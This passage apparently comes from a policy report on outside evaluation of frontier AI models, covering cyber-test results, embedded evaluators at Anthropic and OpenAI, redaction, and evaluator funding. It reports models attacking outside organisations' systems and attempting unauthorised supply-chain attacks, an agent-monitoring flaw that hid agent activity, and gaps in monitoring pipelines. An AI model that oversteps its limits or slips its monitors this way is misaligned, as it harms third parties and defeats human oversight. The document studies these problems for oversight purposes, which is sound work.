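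Irregular and AISI each tested OpenAI's models for abilities close to these. FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's test suites, uses real software and hardware, so it is mainly relevant to the first part of the definition. Another, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can plan an attack, adapt, and recover when a step fails. AISI's test, Zero Energy, is relevant to the second part. It is a simulated company network that AISI built over five months in partnership with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no weak route planted for the model to find.

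| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | – |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | – |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | – |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% | – |
| Zero Energy, completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy, median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
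| Zero Energy, median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a large improvement on FrontierCyber. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium, so Irregular's labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for models. Neither model solved an elite challenge. If those challenges resemble the well-protected systems in OpenAI's definition, the results only partly support the first way of reaching Critical.

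*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13, about a week before the launch. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier networks. The twelve successes are strong evidence of reliability under the test's conditions, since a model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

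The test conditions favoured the model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't apply to the public version, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during an attack that typically lasts 15 hours. AISI had also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access than intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start.

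Because of the error, a verified success in this test proves only that a model can do a somewhat easier task than the one intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same error, its failures suggest that the extra access didn't make the network trivial. Repeating the test with the error corrected would show how much the extra access helped. AISI still judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, which seems reasonable because the models had to find their own way through a well-protected network.

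OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, so AISI's published result was a confirmation. The confirmation is still useful because a developer can have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to understate it. A reputation for building the world's best hacking model may attract security customers, an incentive AISI doesn't share because it has nothing to sell them.

OpenAI's main response to the danger also came before AISI's report. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI watches higher-risk accounts more closely,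 so a user might be caught first.

The clearest reaction to the Zero Energy results came from outside OpenAI, when the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A government test can therefore be useful even if the model stays the same, as long as the people who defend networks act on the results.

### Corrections to developers' claims

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI presented the model as one that excels at "respecting task boundaries". Both statements could be true, since a model might behave better on most tasks and worse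 on one kind. But a customer who read only OpenAI's description would have expected the opposite result in AISI's simulations.

Outside evaluators can make some corrections without access to a model. Reed and colleagues changed the meaning of Google DeepMind's biology scores just by comparing them with published results from human experts. Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which Google DeepMind argued that its models weren't capable of scheming. They used a method for checking such arguments step by step and found important concerns, with only limited contact with the company. A university or a small non-profit could do work like this cheaply. It can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but showing that the conclusion is false usually requires testing the model.

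### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether developers usually act on what outside evaluators find. It covers 1,120 findings about frontier models, taken from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations dating from March 2023 to August 2026.

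Most of those findings didn't call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a public response from the company. They counted a response as adequate if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate to the risk and explicitly connected to the finding by the company. By this test, 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, had no adequate response. The researchers found some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

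The 86% may include flaws that companies fixed quietly or fixed publicly without crediting anyone, so it is not the share of warnings they ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. Some quiet fixes are likely, because AISI's red team tells developers about weaknesses directly and companies have good reason not to publicize how someone got around their safeguards. The latest findings had also been public for only about three months when the study appeared, which is a short time to retrain a model and write about it.

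The 25 adequate responses may instead overstate the effect of outside evaluation. A company might credit an outsider for a fix its own staff had already planned, since this is easy to do and makes the company look responsive. Public documents also won't show that a company postponed a release by a month after a worrying result unless someone mentions it. The study therefore provides little evidence about delays, which may matter more to a government than any of the other effects.

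The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that recommends embedded assessments, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny. But the case for a formal response procedure is similar whether the true figure is 14% or 57%, because either way an official who reads about a dangerous flaw can't tell whether the company has fixed it.

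### Which evaluations become public

The published evaluations are an unrepresentative sample of those that evaluators ran or wanted to run. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, so a company that refuses all outside evaluators is missing from the published pre-release tests. Evaluators and developers also influence which results are published, and their incentives may conflict. Evaluators have more to write about when they find a problem, while developers may prefer that the public see reassuring results.

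Suppose evaluators run 100 tests and 20 of them reveal a serious problem. If all 20 of those results are published along with only 20 of the 80 clean ones, half of the published results will show a problem. If developers instead keep 15 of the bad results confidential and allow every clean one to be published, the figure falls to 5 in 85, or about 6%. The true rate is 20% in both cases, but readers can't work that out from the published reports.

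The selection can also penalise openness. Only OpenAI's models have published results on Zero Energy, though AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, the test can't show whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at hacking or were simply tested first. The Hugging Face investigation has the same weakness. It followed an already public attack on an outside company, and OpenAI chose to invite the investigators. They might never have heard about an incident that stayed inside a developer's own network.

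Medicine had this problem with drug trials, because companies could run several and publish only the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its sponsors registered it before enrolling the first patient, so outsiders can at least see which results are missing. A government institute could keep a similar register of AI evaluations, recording who began testing which model and when, without disclosing test questions. The register would still leave out developers that refuse to be tested, unless the institute also recorded their refusals.

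## What access, time and freedom to publish do evaluators need?

A register could show that an evaluator tested a model, but not how much access the evaluator had. One evaluator may have an ordinary customer account, while another may work in the developer's office. Both can call their work an independent evaluation, but their reports can support very different conclusions.

### Six levels of access

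Access comes in rough steps, from what anyone can buy to what normally only an employee gets.

| What the evaluator gets | A question this access can answer | A question it can't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public model | Can an ordinary customer get around the safeguards? | What could the model do without them? |
| A pre-release version | Does the model have a dangerous ability while the developer can still delay the launch? | Will the version that customers get behave the same way? |
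| A version without safeguards | How much could the model help an attacker if the safeguards failed? | How hard would it be for an attacker to defeat them? |
| Raw reasoning and weights | Are there signs that the model recognised the test? | Does the company look for such signs when the model works on its own systems? |
| Company documents and staff | What rules has the company set for its own use of AI? | Do the live systems follow those rules? |
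| Embedded assessment | Can an agent inside the company escape monitoring today? | Will the company fix what the evaluators find? |

Anyone who can use a public model as a customer can test it, so the developer has little say over what the evaluator publishes. But the results can mislead, because when a model refuses a task, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or declines to use it. An evaluator who tests the model alone may also underrate it, because much of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

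Pre-release access gives the developer time to act on problems that evaluators find. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities including scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work, and let the teams use their own methods. But an early version is still changing, as Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 showed.

Access to a version of the model without safeguards lets evaluators measure what the model can do. An agency also needs the safeguards tested, because the right response to a dangerous ability depends on how strong they are.

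Developers usually keep a model's raw reasoning from customers, although it can be very informative. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that monitoring programs caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52% when they couldn't. An evaluator with the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability comes out. Solaiman noted that other researchers may need the weights just to reproduce a test. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who steals them has the product.

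Documents and interviews let evaluators examine the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets could appear in the public report. The method's weakness is that METR had to rely partly on what companies told it about their own systems.

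Evaluators inside the company can test its monitoring systems directly. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitoring would probably have missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A good written description of the monitoring might not have revealed the flaw, because Anthropic's staff presumably didn't know about it.

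More access isn't always worth the effort. SecureBio's virology test, for example, required no special access. An agency should match the access to the question, but questions about how labs train models and use them internally require far more access than evaluators have usually had.

### Risks that arise before release

Tests just before release are meant to protect the public. But developers use new models on their own code and experiments before then, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. Such a model may be able to access the company's model weights, its safety tests and the systems that train its successors.

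The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally. Charnock and colleagues describe similar incidents at two other developers. Anthropic ran hacking tests on machines that it believed were isolated but that had live internet access, and its models got into the production systems of three organisations. A misconfigured test at Meta let a model compromise another company's systems. An evaluation at launch, however thorough, would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

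Training can also cause problems that are hard to find in the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software rewards a model for good results, and the model gradually does more of whatever earned the reward. Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error on its part, these rewards depended partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. An evaluator who later read that reasoning might find nothing wrong with it, and would need the training records to know that it deserved less trust.

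A company's safeguards for internal use also depend on several steps in sequence, so a good figure for one step can hide a weak overall result. Suppose monitoring covers 95% of agents' activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions within that share, and half of the flags reach a reviewer in time to prevent damage. The company then stops 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 38%, of harmful actions, but could truthfully advertise 95% coverage. METR's first visit to Anthropic dealt with coverage and accuracy but apparently not with what happened after a flag. Anthropic has said it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its reasoning monitors weren't running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

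### How long the work takes

Evaluators work in rounds. They ask for records, read them, find they've misunderstood something and ask for more, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI.

Multiplying people by weeks gives a crude measure of how much work an arrangement allows. METR's first visit to Anthropic came to 3 person-weeks. Three people spent six days at OpenAI after the attack, or about 3.6 person-weeks on site, though they did more work elsewhere. METR returned to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for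 four months, which will come to about 100 person-weeks if they all work full time.

The time spent on an assessment does not measure the evaluators' skill or access, and even a long assessment can become outdated. Developers continually change their monitoring, permissions and models, so a finding from March may no longer hold in June. This is the main argument for keeping evaluators in place instead of inviting them back occasionally.

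### Proposed conditions

Stosz and colleagues (2025) proposed minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and transparency about its work. Meeting only some of these conditions doesn't help much, because the public gets no evidence from an evaluator who can't publish and only weak evidence from one who barely examined the model. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for them too.

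Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an evaluation starts.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
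| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with flexible-length reviews as a stopgap |
| When does it happen? | At the developer's discretion, periodically, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree all of them in advance |
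| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

Some of the recommendations would close loopholes. The developer should give evaluators any further information they ask for, or tell them its particular reason for refusing. It could redact sensitive material from the report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a reply explaining which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, then report on its progress. This would create the public record of responses that the Belfer Center researchers mostly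 could not find.

The proposal is more cautious about reporting to government. Charnock and colleagues would send serious, unresolved problems to a government body only when other mechanisms have failed, and they see this as a later step, once embedded assessments have matured. Telling the board can lead to action, because the board can replace a chief executive. But directors have duties to the company, and they may see a danger that falls mostly on outsiders as less urgent than a minister would.

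They suggest exit clauses as one option for reassuring developers, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This conflicts with the rest of the plan because a company could leave whenever the findings looked bad, which would bring back the selection problem in published evaluations. An evaluator that accepts such a clause should at least keep the right to announce that the developer withdrew.

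### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

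Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access. A company could plausibly say it had honoured the accord after paying an outside firm to test its public model for a week.

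Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab. The OpenAI terms below come from statements by OpenAI and Apollo, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

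| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risk assessments by METR | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, divided among four assessors |
| Access | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | "Some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
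| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; one training run for METR's first phase |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports; Goodfire shares what it learns as the work goes on |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

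OpenAI's assessors have different jobs. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports that view, because the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be the people it is assessing.

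Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating to those weaker commitments. Former OpenAI safety researchers also objected to the conditions.

OpenAI says that this is a first phase and that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the responsible engineers. That is far more access than most outside evaluators have ever had. But METR's first phase covers a single training run, while an employee who investigates risks can follow a problem from one run to another. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get whatever they request unless the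 developer has a specific reason to refuse. By that standard, the critics are right about the first phase, though later phases could still fulfil the pledge.

Apollo's agreement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's terms with METR, because it expressly rules out redacting a finding just for being unfavourable. Unusually, it also bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since one engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But some facts are never written down, such as whether a manager told the team to ignore an alarm, and the rule gives OpenAI a good deal of control over whether Apollo can report them.

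Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, too close to the company's employees, and without any authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement, but those terms don't resolve the objection about authority. A bank examiner represents a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR's main power is to publish, and to say publicly if Anthropic ends its access.

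### What redaction did in practice

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the best test so far of how useful the right to publish is. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This was broader than the set categories it announced in October, perhaps because the work had started in August. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings.

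METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had informed them most, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

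The explanation is plausible, because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information its competitors would want. But METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers have METR's judgement and a fairly good idea of what it rests on, but neither they nor outside experts can check it against the hidden evidence.

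The redactions don't seem to have protected Anthropic from disagreement. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review had much worse formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication and remove any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they presumably knew fewer secrets. A report may therefore have fewer redactions because its evaluator saw less.

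Anthropic didn't use its veto, but having one creates the same selection problem as an exit clause. A right to redact is less harmful than a veto, as long as the evaluator can say what kind of evidence is missing.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI has shown that talking can be risky. On October 1, 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

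A week later the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled anything. They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had previously been a normal part of the job. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports both statements.

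The public can't tell who is right because it doesn't know what information was shared or what permission the researchers thought they had. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, or it could hardly let anyone into its offices. But whether or not the three did anything wrong, other employees who aren't sure what is allowed may decide to tell an evaluator only what is already in a document. A written rule could reduce that fear by stating what staff may tell embedded evaluators, through which channels, and that the company won't discipline them for it.

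### Trade secrets, security and legal exposure

Developers have real reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators work on site. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product, or pick up the habits and tricks that make one company's training work better than another's, and no contract can make them forget what they learned.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts may examine a rival's source code on a secured computer, but every inspection is recorded and they can't take copies away. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest adapting these practices to AI and adding a waiting period before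 evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough limits, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

Evaluators take their own precautions to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

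Security is a reason for caution about remote access. If an evaluator works from its own offices, an attacker who breaks into its network could steal the login for an unreleased model. METR (2026) has disclosed two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Working at the developer, on its machines, avoids much of this danger, so the deepest form of access can also be the safest for the company. This is presumably one reason METR's staff at Anthropic now use company equipment.

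The legal problem is harder to solve. If an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring failed, a court may be able to demand the document. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They propose that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

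While the assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in can end up with more evidence against it than a careless competitor that keeps them out. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be worthless. Legally requiring assessments of every large developer would remove the unfairness, but developers would still risk damaging findings.

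Nearly all of these remedies also give the developer some control over the evaluator. A confidentiality agreement that protects trade secrets can also hide failures, and an escort who keeps visitors away from unrelated projects can hear their questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such evaluators, including their access and independence.

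### What an agency should ask about an outside report

An official who receives an outside evaluation should first check what the evaluators examined and when. A report on an early version of a model, or on monitoring that the developer has since rebuilt, may be accurate but no longer relevant. If the evaluators saw only a sample of the records, the official also needs to know who selected it.

The official should next find out what the evaluators asked for and didn't get. A good report lists the refused requests and the developer's reasons. If it lists none, the official should ask why, because the evaluators may have received everything they wanted or may not have been allowed to mention a refusal.

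It also matters whether the evaluators could have published the opposite conclusion. A favourable report is weaker evidence than it looks if the developer had a veto or could withdraw before publication. If the developer could only redact, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on whether the conclusions rest on the removed material, as they do in METR's November report.

Government officials can handle secrets, so an agency could ask the developer to show it the redacted evidence that the public can't see, under terms similar to CAISI's testing agreements, which already cover confidential material. The agency's own experts could then interpret the ambiguous parts without knowing what METR concluded from them. If the developer refuses, the agency has only the opinion of METR's well-placed experts. That may still be the best evidence available, but officials shouldn't describe it as a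 result they have verified.

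## Who pays and chooses the evaluator, and does it affect the findings?

Officials who cannot check an evaluator's judgement themselves need to know what the evaluator could have lost by reaching a different one. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire another next time, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose future work, even if the contract guarantees its fee for the current job.

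The temptation to soften a harsh report depends on the sums involved. Suppose a developer's future contracts are worth *V* to an evaluator, and a harsh report lowers the chance of getting them by *d*. On average, the harsh report costs the evaluator *d* × *V*. Softening it costs an average of *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that someone finds out and *L* is what the evaluator would then lose in reputation and other business. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften its report whenever *d* × *V* was larger than *q* × *L*. For example, if the contracts are worth $2 million and a harsh report lowers the chance of getting them by 30 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator an average of $600,000. If the chance of discovery is 2% and discovery would cost $10 million, softening the report costs an average of $200,000.

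Few evaluators would knowingly falsify a result for money, but financial pressure can still influence small decisions that nobody would call dishonest, such as whether to run one more round of tests or how strongly to word a summary.

Letting the developer choose its evaluator causes a problem even when every evaluator is honest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top grade. Suppose each of five agencies has a 30% chance of honestly misjudging a risky security and giving it the top grade. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives it the top grade is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Investors who see only that grade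 learn very little. The US government had officially designated the rating agencies, so a list of approved evaluators doesn't solve the problem if the company can still pick from it.

### How evaluators depend on developers

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges clients a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation. These rules prevent clients from paying extra for favourable findings, but they can't remove the incentive to please a client in the hope of another contract.

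In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It also set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. Customers are more likely to buy these tools if they believe their agents need watching, which could give Apollo a reason to favour alarming findings over reassuring ones.

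METR avoids fees and relies mainly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a less strict policy of accepting donations from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

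Developers still give METR a significant amount of free computing, including roughly $400,000 worth from OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Donors could in principle pay for computing instead, but METR can't buy access to unreleased models and company records without the developer's consent.

METR has acknowledged that this need for access affected its work. In its pilot study of four developers in early 2026, it let companies withdraw silently until they approved any non-public information for the report. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for strong working relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions. No developer had paid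 METR, so a ban on fees wouldn't have removed this pressure.

An evaluator can receive money from a company's employees without receiving it from the company. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so most of these donations came from employees of a competitor of the company it assesses. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but it had carried out none when it last updated the policy. Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluates Anthropic's models, are both non-profits, but an official can't tell from that status who paid for a particular evaluation.

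Shared staff and shared donors are harder to trace. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organisation. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map and doesn't consider it exhaustive.

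None of these connections shows that anyone changed a finding. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Many donors in this circle also fear an AI catastrophe, so their influence could just as easily make findings more alarming. But Bak-Coleman is arguing about public trust as well as actual bias. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR similarly considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

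The usual conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover financial interests that an evaluator already holds. Stosz and colleagues, for example, would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum's standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The omission of job offers seems serious because AI companies pay far more than most evaluators can. Someone who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to evaluate it leniently now, and may own no shares to disclose.

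### Anthropic's criteria and the Accenture deal

In October 2026, Anthropic published criteria under which its evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

A month earlier, Anthropic had chosen Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

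That second relationship is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 signatories that appeared on the day of the Accenture announcement. Under the letter's conditions, frontier companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, make any payment depend on the findings, or have other significant business with them, which a very large Claude Code deployment appears to be.

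It is less clear whether the deal meets Anthropic's own criteria. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal payments of $200 million a year, that would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose the contract. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and $200 million a year would matter much more to Faculty. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe could make those customers hesitate.

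### The experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on company-paid auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. The auditors measured each plant's emissions several times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

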